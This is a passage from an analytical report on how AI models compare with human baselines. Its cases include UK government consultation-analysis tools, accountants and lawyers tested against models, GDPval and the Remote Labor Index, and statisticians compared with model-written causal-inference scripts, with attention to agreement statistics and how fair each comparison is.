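| Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier evaluation) | 60% | 62% (earlier evaluation) |
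| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64% to 69% | 55% |
| Pathways to Work | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% | 65% |

Among the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of the replies to a question, the average theme moved half a place in the order and none moved more than three. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of replies, so the list of themes seems more complete than Scotland's.

Since the consultation was about disability benefits, the Incubator also checked whether Consult did worse on replies from disabled people. Reviewers changed its themes on 27.0% of those replies and on 27.6% of replies from people who said they were not disabled. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815 respectively. These results are reassuring about mistakes that reviewers noticed, but the check would have missed any misreading of disabled people's replies that reviewers shared or let pass.

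The department decided to use Consult on the full consultation. The themes came from replies that had arrived before the closing date, so after the consultation closed, the Incubator had reviewers check another 200 replies per question in case the later ones were different. The F1 score on these replies was 0.849.

### Why reviewers agreed more with Consult than with each other

The Incubator for AI concluded from these results that Consult's choices matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers' choices matched each other, and were therefore at least as good as those of a human process. But the reviewers were editing Consult's work, which alone could produce this result.

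Suppose a trainee, rather than Consult, had ticked the themes, and two reviewers each left 73% of the trainee's answers unchanged. If they decided independently which answers to change, both would keep the trainee's answer on about 53% of replies (0.73 × 0.73) and both would change it on about 7%. Even if they always made the same change, they would agree with each other on only about 60% of replies, while each would agree with the trainee on 73%. The trainee would seem to understand the replies better than either reviewer, but only because the reviewers started from the trainee's answers. The same thing happens whenever reviewers independently leave more than half of the answers unchanged.

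The design allowed for a different result. If all the reviewers had made the same corrections, they would have agreed with each other on every reply and with Consult on only 73%. They actually agreed with each other on 65% of replies, more than the 60% that independent editing could produce. So they probably tended to correct the same replies, assuming they also left about 73% unchanged in the first phase.

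The comparison between phases is still harder to interpret because the themes changed. Clearer themes help people as well as Consult to agree, but no one measured how well two reviewers agreed on the final list in the second phase. The difference between phases could be large. On replies that arrived through a campaign website, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.48 with each other in the first phase, and Consult's F1 with them was 0.46 and 0.42. In the second phase, Consult's F1 with a single reviewer was about 0.86. The Incubator took the two phases together as a sign that Consult matched people and might surpass them, but Consult was slightly behind on the replies where the evaluation compared it with two reviewers.

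*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may also have affected how carefully reviewers edited. A reviewer who agrees with Consult only has to save the page, while one who disagrees has to work out what to change. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each reply. They clearly didn't accept everything, though, since they removed 6,498 themes and added 19,047, which required noticing that Consult had missed them. They must have rewritten a large part of its work on the campaign replies in the first phase.

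### The Department for Transport's blind test

An evaluator can avoid anchoring by having people label the replies before seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test. The department developed the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tool uses Google's Gemini models and assigns a theme to a reply only if most of several model runs agree.

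| | People worked blind | People edited the tool's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 11 | 7 |
| **Replies** | 9,098 | 720 |
| **Precision** | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Recall** | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **F1** | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| **Kappa** | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The precision figures differ most. In the blind test, the tool ticked many themes that people had not. When people saw such ticks beforehand, they seem to have kept most of them. This may be anchoring, or the ticks may have drawn their attention to themes they would have missed working alone.

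But the gap of 0.18 in F1 isn't all due to editing, because the two tests used different questions. The blind test used a call for ideas on transport strategy and surveys that the Turing Institute ran with paid online respondents. The editing test used a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. Within the blind test, F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question. The tool also applied themes written by people in the blind test, whereas in the editing test it applied themes that it had mostly proposed itself and officials had then revised.

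The department's evaluation contains another sign that editing raises agreement, this time without AI. When two researchers separately labelled 50 replies to a question about transport strategy, their kappa was 0.77. For two more questions from the same call for ideas, each researcher labelled all the replies to one question and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work, and their agreement score was 0.99. The questions differed here too, and a tenth was only about 20 replies, but agreement this close would be surprising if they had labelled the replies separately.

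### How far people agreed with each other

For ten questions, an annex gives the agreement between people as well as their agreement with the tool. Both figures are kappas.

| Replies | How people worked | Between people | Tool and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight survey questions, labelled by crowd workers | Blind | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| One question on transport strategy, labelled by researchers | Blind | 0.77 | 0.60 |
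| Kharkiv survey, reviewed by researchers | Edited the tool's answers | 0.75 | 0.92 |

On each of the eight survey questions, the tool agreed with the crowd workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05. This is better evidence for the tool than anything in the Consult evaluations, because the workers had not seen its answers, although they are not the people it would replace.

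The transport strategy question is the only blind comparison between the tool and the department's own researchers, who agreed with each other much more than with the tool. The researchers had an advantage because they drew up the themes together and discussed new ones as they went along. Civil servants who analyse a real consultation have the same advantage, so the baseline should include it. The result comes from 50 replies to one question, and a department would need many more before relying on it. The tool did much better than people only on the Kharkiv survey, where people edited the tool's answers.

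The tool's ranking of themes by how common they were also matched people's less closely in the blind test than in the Consult evaluations. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.86, where 1 means the same order, but it was 0.51 on the transport strategy question. The Department for Transport explains that two-thirds of the themes on that question were almost equally common, so small differences in the counts moved them several places.

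### What the Department for Transport decided

The department has used the tool on four live consultations and calls for evidence, with about 200,000 replies. It estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. It has made formal checks of the ticks optional and asks officials to spend their time reviewing the list of themes and reading replies for the final report.

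The list of themes needs more attention, because the tool can't assign a missing theme to any reply. In a blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75%. There is no human baseline for this part of the job. The department looked for studies comparing the themes that separate teams had drawn up from the same replies, and found none. It is therefore unclear whether a second team of officials would have found more or fewer of the first team's themes than the tool did.

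The department had hoped to use the model's own probabilities to find doubtful theme labels, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does with injury codes, but the model gave every label a probability close to 1, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. Officials instead see a confidence interval around the share of replies that mention each theme. The interval accounts for chance in who replied but not for the tool's errors in labelling replies, so it is probably too narrow.

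The department also checked for bias using three of the survey questions that people had labelled blind, which makes this a stronger test than the one for Pathways to Work. Average F1 scores differed by no more than about three points between groups defined by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But all the respondents came from a website that pays people to complete surveys, so the sample probably included few people who struggle to write in English.

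### What agreement says about accuracy

Apart from the 2024 test, none of these evaluations of Consult had reference answers separate from the reviewers' choices. They measured agreement and used it to draw conclusions about quality, which can be valid if people and the model make mistakes independently.

Each tick box is a question with two possible answers, since the theme is either in the reply or not. Suppose two reviewers each get 90% of such questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

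0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

A perfect model would agree with each of them 90% of the time, whenever that reviewer was right. So a model that is better than the reviewers will agree with them more than they agree with each other. In general, if each reviewer's accuracy is *a* and the model's is *m*, then

agreement with the model − agreement between reviewers = (*m* − *a*) × (2*a* − 1)

If reviewers are right more than half the time, this is positive only when the model is more accurate than they are. If the model agreed with each reviewer 85% of the time, its accuracy would be about 94%. The Incubator's reasoning would therefore be sound if the reviewers had worked blind and made mistakes independently of each other and of Consult.

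A model's agreement with human reviewers is an unreliable measure of its accuracy when the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers both misread the same 8% of replies by taking sarcasm literally, and each makes unrelated mistakes on another 2%. Each is 90% accurate, but they agree with each other about 96% of the time. A perfect model agrees with each of them only 90% of the time, so it looks worse than a second reviewer. A model that misreads only the sarcastic replies is right 92% of the time, but it agrees with each reviewer 98% of the time, so it looks better than both the reviewers and the perfect model.

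When a reviewer edits Consult's labels and overlooks an error, the error becomes part of the reviewer's own answer, and the evaluation counts it as agreement. Blind labelling, where reviewers don't see Consult's labels, prevents this, but it doesn't remove misreadings that people and models share.

The 2024 test shows why a reference is useful even when it is only one experienced person's opinion. Consult agreed with the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two ordinary advisers agreed with each other at the same rate. From those two figures alone, an official would probably have judged Consult and the advisers equally accurate. But the advisers agreed with the senior adviser 70% to 73% of the time, which put them ahead of Consult. Like the insurer's clerks and senior handlers, though, they may have shared some of the senior adviser's habits, which would have raised their scores.

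Labelling replies blind, without seeing the tool's ticks, is not much slower than editing those ticks. The six hours of human work in the 2024 test come to 18 seconds per reply if that total covers both advisers, or 36 seconds if each adviser worked six hours. Reviewers who edited Consult's ticks took a median of 19 to 23 seconds. A department could have two officials label a few hundred replies in a day, before anyone sees the tool's ticks.

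## Accountants, lawyers and other professionals measured against models

Closing a company's books or researching a point of law takes hours at professional rates, so tests of skilled work tend to involve few people or few tasks, and their results depend heavily on who those people are and what help they have. By contrast, an official can sort a consultation reply in less than a minute, so a department can afford to test several officials on hundreds of replies.

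### Twelve accountants and the month-end close

In the month-end close, accountants check that a company's records are complete and work out its final figures for the month. In October 2026 Mercor, which sells evaluation data to AI developers, published a comparison of accountants and models on this work. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, who had about five and a half years' experience on average, and gave them four scenarios (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). In each scenario, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and submit a table of results.

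The accountants scored 37% on average. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

Models have only recently outscored the accountants. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored close to zero, o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some budget models still score below the accountants, so a firm that chose a model on price alone could end up with less accurate work than it has now.

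Mercor also divided the cost of the work by the number of marking criteria it met. At the median US accountant's wage, accountants cost $10.35 for each criterion they met, 49 times Opus 5's $0.21. That ratio reflects both price and accuracy. If the 37% is the share of criteria the accountants met, they cost about $3.83 for each criterion they attempted, which is 18 times the model's cost per criterion met, and their mistakes account for the rest of the gap. These figures don't include the wages of whoever checks the model's work.

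Twenty perfect attempts are good evidence that Opus 5 handles these four scenarios reliably, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle other companies' books, because the test contains only four sets of files.

### Why the accountants scored so low

Accountants probably don't get most of their figures wrong in their normal work, since their employers would notice. Their 37% accuracy has a lot to do with the test.

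Mercor simplified the scenarios from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping and month-end work. The benchmark's task writers had tried to make models fail by adding realistic but easily missed requirements that built on one another. If a table has ten figures, each calculated from the one before, an accountant who makes a mistake on the fourth gets only the first three right and scores 30%. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, and the actual average fell between the two. One task writer said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

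The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history at the company, so the test was closer to a temp's first day than to an employee's usual month-end. Someone who has closed the same books for two years knows which supplier always invoices late and which manager to ring about it. The model lacked this knowledge too, but people rely on it more in their normal work, so its absence probably hurt the accountants more.

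Barton describes the participants as junior, although many firms would have promoted a licensed accountant with five years' experience. If anything, this makes the model's result more impressive. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that tests like its own are informative, but Barton writes that the company considered not publishing because it feared people would misread the results, and that this evidence does not show that accountants can be replaced.

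Despite these objections, Opus 5 beat the best of the 12 accountants by a clear margin. When someone has gathered all the necessary files and written down exactly what they want, the model does the searching and arithmetic better than these accountants did alone. An accounting firm would learn more about its own position by testing staff on clients they already know, with the usual manager's review, and scoring the figures the client would have received.

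Auditors, who check books that others have prepared, may be harder to match. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), published a month before Mercor's study, found that leading models completed large parts of an audit file much faster than auditors but did not produce work that a firm could use without professional review. The models often met many of a task's marking criteria but failed others, so their scores depend heavily on how a test combines the criteria. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 97% of the time would score 97% with partial credit. If it had to meet all 20, and its failures were unrelated, it would pass only 54% of tasks (0.97 to the power of 20).

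### Lawyers who did not know about the test

In February 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of lawyers with four legal AI products. Eight law firms supplied the questions, documents, ideal answers and the points a correct answer had to contain. They chose tasks that lawyers do in practice, such as finding a clause in a lease or summarising a new regulation.

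For the human baseline, Vals AI wanted "average" lawyers and asked Cognia Law, a legal services company, to find independent ones with suitable skills. The lawyers received the same instructions as the AI products, presented as an ordinary client assignment, and had two weeks to reply. They did not know they were in a study, whereas Mercor's accountants almost certainly knew, because they were closing the books of companies they didn't work for.

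| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting text and data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Amending and comparing contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

Harvey Assistant, the best product, has a contract score of 65.0% in one part of the study and 59.4% in another, but the lawyers scored higher than either. The margins of error Vals AI reports match one standard error for the number of points it checked. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, so the four-point lead in extracting text could easily be due to chance.

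Lawyers lost some marks by being brief. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem. All the AI products mentioned it. A model grader checked each answer against a list of required points, and a longer answer is more likely to include them all. Vals AI found that longer answers tended to score higher on some tasks. It also suggests that the lawyers wrote so little because they weren't told who would read the answer or why, which they would normally know.

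Brevity doesn't explain every mistake. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she testified. The lawyers being tested counted the three listed on page 2. Page 14 shows that two more, who appeared for the company, also represented her as its chief executive. Vincent AI was the only AI product that identified this.

The lawyers did best where the work involved changing a contract or searching widely. The AI products tended to paste standard wording into a clause without adapting it, and they had trouble telling old text from new in a marked-up document. However, Vals AI tested the vendors' general assistants on this task rather than the features the vendors had built for it. For company filings, the lawyers could use Google and the regulator's search page, while the only AI product left in that part of the study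 received only the question. Law firms have Google, so the baseline should include that part of the lawyers' advantage.

The vendors, unlike the lawyers, could withdraw a product from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report, Harvey withdrew from filings research, and vLex withdrew from chronologies. Companies are more likely to withdraw bad results than good ones, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal AI products perform in general. At least one of the vendors was also a customer of Vals AI.

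### Legal research with human graders

Vals AI tested legal research separately in a *VLAIR* study published in October 2025, using 200 questions from law firms. This time the lawyers came from an American firm and had experience researching the law for clients. They could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it, which removed the doubts about the model grader. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

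The lawyers scored 69% and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Ordinary ChatGPT, one of the four, was about as accurate as the specialist legal products but cited weaker sources. The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten types of question. According to Vals AI, the lawyers were stronger when a question required a deeper understanding of context or a judgment that combined several sources.

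Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. Together these would give the products a lead of about 21 points:

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21

The lead in the overall scores is only 5 to 9 points. Those scores are a safer guide than the margins, which Vals AI may have calculated from whichever product did best on each question, a choice no law firm could have made in advance.

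Here too, vendors could choose whether to publish their results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies did not take part, and that at least one major vendor did but kept its results private.

Two other studies used more senior people. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test against companies' in-house lawyers, who had ten years' experience on average. It covered only drafting tasks of junior to middling difficulty. In June 2026 Stanford researchers published a comparison with 16 law professors on 40 questions about contract law. According to LeoDex's *Stanford Study*, a news report, the AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, and graders flagged 12% of the professors' answers as potentially harmful, against 3.5% of the models'. Those comparisons are weaker evidence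 than they seem because they cover only 40 questions. Still, the results make it harder to argue that models beat lawyers only because researchers hired mediocre ones. They don't show whether professors are a good baseline for a law firm, since professors rarely draft contracts for a firm's clients.

### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

Graders can mark the answer to a legal question against a list of required points, but this doesn't work very well for a slide deck or a floor plan. For such work, they can compare two versions and pick the better one. OpenAI used this method for GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, estate agents, film editors and engineers. The name refers to gross domestic product, because OpenAI chose the occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy.

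In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues compare models with professionals on real work. A professional turns a piece of their work into a request, with any files needed, and supplies a finished version. The models get the same request and files. Other experts in the occupation then rank the unlabeled versions. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, each model made three attempts at every task and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Comparisons took more than an hour each on average.

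This is a demanding human baseline. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI had interviewed and tested them before they joined. Each task took them about seven hours on average. They were also reproducing work they had chosen themselves, so they knew exactly what the request meant, whereas an employee given an assignment by a busy manager often doesn't.

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who noticed these clues could have marked the models' work up or down according to their opinion of AI.

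In the first *GDPval* results, published in 2025, experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster gives about 74% for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model.

All of these figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If they tied on a tenth of tasks and split the rest evenly, the model would have "won or tied" 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore somewhat further behind than it looked.

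Two graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and this affects how to read the highest scores. As a simplification, suppose that one version is always truly better, that graders never call a tie, and that each grader picks the better version with probability *q*, independently of the others. The arithmetic is then the same as for two reviewers of consultation replies:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82

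Under these assumptions, a model whose work was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. Real graders probably agree more often when one version is much better, and ties add to the score, so the true maximum must be higher. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, but many of the 15% of comparisons it lost could reflect disagreements about taste rather than better work by the professional.

### How the same model scored 85% and 6%

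GPT-5.5 was also tested on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, and successfully completed 6.3% of them. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with the version a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, judged by what a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, animation, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of human work and $200.

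The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. A language model can write a memo or fill in a spreadsheet directly, but it has to operate specialist software to animate a product or draw a building, and then judge whether the result looks right. GDPval also contains some design and video files, but much of its list of occupations consists of lawyers, accountants, nurses and managers.

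The evaluators also answer different questions. GDPval graders choose the better of two documents, so a model's report with an awkward chart can still win if the professional's report is dull. Evaluators of freelance work judge whether the client could use it, so a video with out-of-sync sound is likely to fail even if the rest is good.

Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of the 240 projects when the benchmark launched, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 16.1%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model at high effort, which would be about 99 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

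The automation rate weights all projects equally, whatever their size. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, and the average of $600 is three times the median, so a few expensive projects must account for much of the money. If Fable 5.2 mostly succeeds on the small ones, it is completing well under 41.3% of the work by value.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean a model could do everything a professional does. Patwardhan and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own test, and found that models did worse when the request contained less context. An office that mainly writes reports might have learned something useful from GPT-5.5's 84.9% in the spring of 2026, but a design studio that dismissed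 its animators because of that score would have made an expensive mistake.

### The average person, the best person and someone who does not exist

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on maintaining building equipment such as boilers and chillers. Each multiple-choice question describes the sensor readings that set off an alert and asks what a technician should inspect or repair. Nine practitioners answered 40 of the questions. They averaged 45%, but the best scored 67.5% and the worst 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

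A model that scored 60% would be more accurate than the average practitioner and far more accurate than the worst, but less accurate than the best. The best practitioner answered 27 of the 40 questions correctly. No model in the study was significantly more accurate than that, but with so few questions, a model would have needed about 35 correct answers for the difference to be significant.

Part of the best practitioner's lead was probably luck. If all nine had been equally good, with a true accuracy of 45%, chance alone would typically have put the top scorer at about 57% on a test this short. An organisation that uses its best person as the baseline should choose that person using one set of cases and measure their accuracy on another.

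On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the reference answer. If they had all guessed at random among the four options, this would have happened on about three questions, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong options on most of the 12. They may have shared a mistaken habit. The engineers who wrote the rules may also have had a different idea of good practice, and some of the "wrong" repairs may have been sensible. Leading models gave the reference answer on ten of the 12.

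De Silva and colleagues also found that the models depended partly on familiar patterns. The leading model scored 73.6% on the full benchmark and lost 13.8 points on a version that offered up to ten options. When the researchers reversed the conditions in the question to make the original answer wrong, the model still chose that answer 63% of the time. The practitioners did not take these versions, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same mistakes.

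*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, the best human submission for each task. Its 100 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation from a folder of notes and pictures, would take an assistant or intern a little over two hours on average. The best model scored 17.91 and the human baseline was 27.79. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are cheaper and faster than people but have not approached the quality of human work.

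The best submissions on each task, taken together, may describe a worker who does not exist. Suppose two assistants and a model do the same two tasks.

| | Presentation | Spreadsheet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| **Assistant B** | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| **Best submission on each task** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Model** | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The model scores ten points higher than either assistant and ten points lower than the baseline of 90. An office could reach 90 only by always giving presentations to A and spreadsheets to B, or by paying both to do everything and keeping the better version. If the office does work that way, 90 is the right baseline. Otherwise, it is higher than the score the office actually achieves. Taking the best of several human attempts while allowing the model only one would put the model at a further disadvantage.

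The most useful baseline is usually the accuracy of whoever would do the work without the model. If each case goes to whoever is free, that is the staff's average accuracy, weighted by how many cases each person handles. The median can mislead because it ignores how bad the worst work is, and customers receive that work too. A firm that could send every case to its best employee should compare the model with that employee. A company that would use the model only for cases it now sends to temporary workers needs to measure those workers' accuracy, and may find that a model much less accurate than its senior staff is still an improvement.

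A human baseline depends on working conditions as much as on the people tested. If a manager checks every table a junior accountant produces, the client sees only the checked version, so testing the junior alone would make it too easy for a model to pass. Giving the model a reviewer but not the junior would make the comparison even less fair.

### After the model passes

Mercor had planned to measure how much a model helps accountants with their work. It dropped the plan because the models scored 100% by themselves, which left no improvement to measure. The comparison with accountants was still informative, but only barely, because if every leading model gets everything right, a buyer can learn from the test that the models are more accurate than the accountants but not which model to buy.

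Evaluators often respond by comparing models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but has no professional's version in the ranking. It gives each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, based on blind comparisons between models. It fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points, and in November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was at the top with 1,866. Under the standard Elo formula, the expected share of wins is

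1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,600 − 1,866) ÷ 400)) ≈ 82%

An accounting firm can learn from this that Opus 5.5 would usually beat the DeepSeek model, but not how either compares with an accountant, because the scale no longer includes human performance.

Developers also move on to other tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists no GDPval score but quotes the ARC Prize Foundation on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The foundation had recorded how many actions people needed, and the model was more efficient than this baseline on 96% of the levels.

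Another response is to set harder tasks, but these can make a human baseline impractical to measure. Barton writes that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. An organisation that still wants such work done would have to test a team for a fair comparison, at considerable expense, or accept that nobody does the work now and judge the result on its own merits.

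A human baseline also goes out of date inside an organisation. Once a model handles the routine cases, staff see mostly difficult ones, so their accuracy will fall even if they are as skilled as before. They also lose practice at routine work. If a firm tests its accountants in 2026 and compares next year's model with the same figure, the people it tested may since have left, changed jobs or lost some of their skill. Testing staff on a small sample of routine cases each quarter would keep the figure current and keep a few people in practice in case the firm has to take the work back.

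## Data analysts: comparing the spread and size of errors

A data analyst's answer is often a number, so unlike a clerk's choice of department for a claim, it can be slightly or wildly wrong. An organisation that only counts wrong answers will miss the difference. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared statisticians with a language model on the size of their errors and on how much the results varied from one attempt to the next.

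### A statistics competition from 2016

The researchers reused a competition held for the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, in which entrants estimated the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. Businesses often face this problem. If ambitious employees sign up for a training course, comparing them with their colleagues will overstate the course's effect, because they would have had some of that success anyway. The analyst has to correct for this using the other data on each person.

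According to *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017), the organisers took 58 variables from a real study of pregnant women and their children, then simulated whether each person was treated and what their outcome was, so they knew the true effect. They made 7,700 datasets, 100 for each of 77 scenarios. Each entrant wrote a single program to analyse all the datasets without seeing any of them. For each dataset, the program had to estimate the effect on the people treated and give a 95% interval.

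Perrett and colleagues count nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians. They add nine entries that the organisers built afterwards from the winners' best features, and six simple or outdated methods they call "historical strawmen". They also gave the competition's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model optimised for programming, and collected 20 separate scripts.

They measured average performance in three ways:

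- **Root mean squared error (RMSE)** is the typical size of a script's errors. The researchers squared each error, averaged the squares over all 7,700 datasets and took the square root. Squaring gives large errors much more weight.
- **Bias** is the plain average of the errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out.
- **Coverage** is the share of the 95% intervals that contain the true effect, and should be about 95%. The researchers also measured the intervals' length, because a script can always raise its coverage by making them uselessly wide.

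The analysts expressed errors and lengths in standard deviations of the outcome. An effect of 0.8 is large on this scale. To measure variation, they calculated the standard deviation of each score across the experts' entries and across the model's scripts.

### What the experts and the model scored

Three of the 20 scripts crashed. Eight used an existing software package for a method called causal forests, and their RMSEs were similar to those of middling entries in the competition. The other nine tried to program a weighting method from scratch. Five of those failed catastrophically, with RMSEs of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. No script matched the best experts, and nearly all had coverage below 95%. Many experts' intervals were also too narrow, but generally less so.

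| Standard deviation across entries | RMSE | Bias | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 0.029 | 0.012 | 1.76 |
| **Model, 17 working scripts** | 58 billion | 792 million | 18 billion |
| **Model, without the two largest outliers** | 709 | 8.67 | 165 |

The experts clearly did better and varied less. But two scripts account for almost all of the billions in the table, so those figures barely reflect the other 15. A manager would learn more from the counts. Someone who asked for one script had a 40% chance of getting a competent one and the same chance of getting one that crashed or failed catastrophically.

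The five catastrophic scripts did worse than a program that ignored the data would have. Dorie and colleagues report that half of the true effects were between 0.57 and 0.79, with a median of 0.68, so a program that always answered 0.68 would have been within about 0.11 on half of the datasets.

### Where the huge errors came from

The weighting method makes untreated people resemble treated ones by giving some of them more weight. An untreated person whose characteristics suggest a probability *p* of treatment gets a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The weight is 1 when *p* is 50%, 99 when *p* is 99%, and about a million when *p* is 99.9999%. The two worst scripts set no limit on *p*, and the very worst also applied the weights to the wrong group. Two other scripts capped *p* at 99%, and neither was among the five with disastrous results. The lack of a cap, which takes one line of code, may therefore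 account for much of the difference between a poor result and an extremely large error.

The published figures also suggest how the errors were distributed. If a script were wrong by the same amount on every dataset, its RMSE would equal its bias, ignoring the sign. If it were wrong on only one of the 7,700 datasets, its RMSE would be about 88 times its bias (the square root of 7,700). The worst script's ratio is 83, which suggests that nearly all of its error came from a single dataset, although errors that cancel out could also produce a high ratio. For the script with an RMSE of about 3, the ratio is only 1.1, so it was probably wrong by a similar amount on nearly every dataset.

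A small error can be more dangerous than a huge one. Anyone who looked at an estimated effect of several trillion standard deviations would notice the mistake, and a simple automatic check could reject it. An estimate that is wrong by half a standard deviation looks normal and may reach the board. There is good reason to automate the check, since Perrett and colleagues doubt that people reliably check a model's work and cite court filings with invented cases as evidence.

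An organisation could also run all 17 working scripts and take the median estimate for each dataset. Even if five of them gave absurd answers, the median would still lie within the range of the other 12.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The experts were a demanding baseline because they specialised in this kind of problem and each team chose a method it knew well. A company's own analysts would probably do worse if they rarely estimate causal effects. The nine later entries are even less like ordinary work, because the organisers wrote them after seeing which methods had won. Two of the organisers, Jennifer Hill and Marc Scott, are also co-authors of the new study.

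Leaving the weak entries, or strawmen, out of the human average may also have made the experts look better. Dorie and colleagues counted 15 entries in this part of the competition, which equals the nine experts plus the six strawmen, so people may have entered some of the strawmen in earnest. Counting those as experts would lower the human average but wouldn't change the finding on variation, since Perrett and colleagues report that people varied far less than the model even with the strawmen included.

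The experts' spread also measures differences between teams, while the model's measures variation in one model's own results. A company that gives all its analysis to one statistician would want to know how consistent that person is.

Perrett and colleagues expect critics to say that better instructions would have helped the model. They reply that writing such instructions takes statistical expertise, so the result would partly measure the person who wrote them. This is a fair reply to the claim that the model equals an expert. But a company that employs a statistician can have that person write the instructions once, then use them for years, so it should test the model with those instructions.

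### Tests with other models

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with either. The closest study, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026), tests a different model on the same competition's data. It describes a tool that Netflix uses for more than 100 analyses a month, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 fills in a template built on tested statistical software, then reviews the result. On 231 of the datasets, the tool's accuracy was competitive with that of 44 other methods, and about 95% of its intervals contained the true value.

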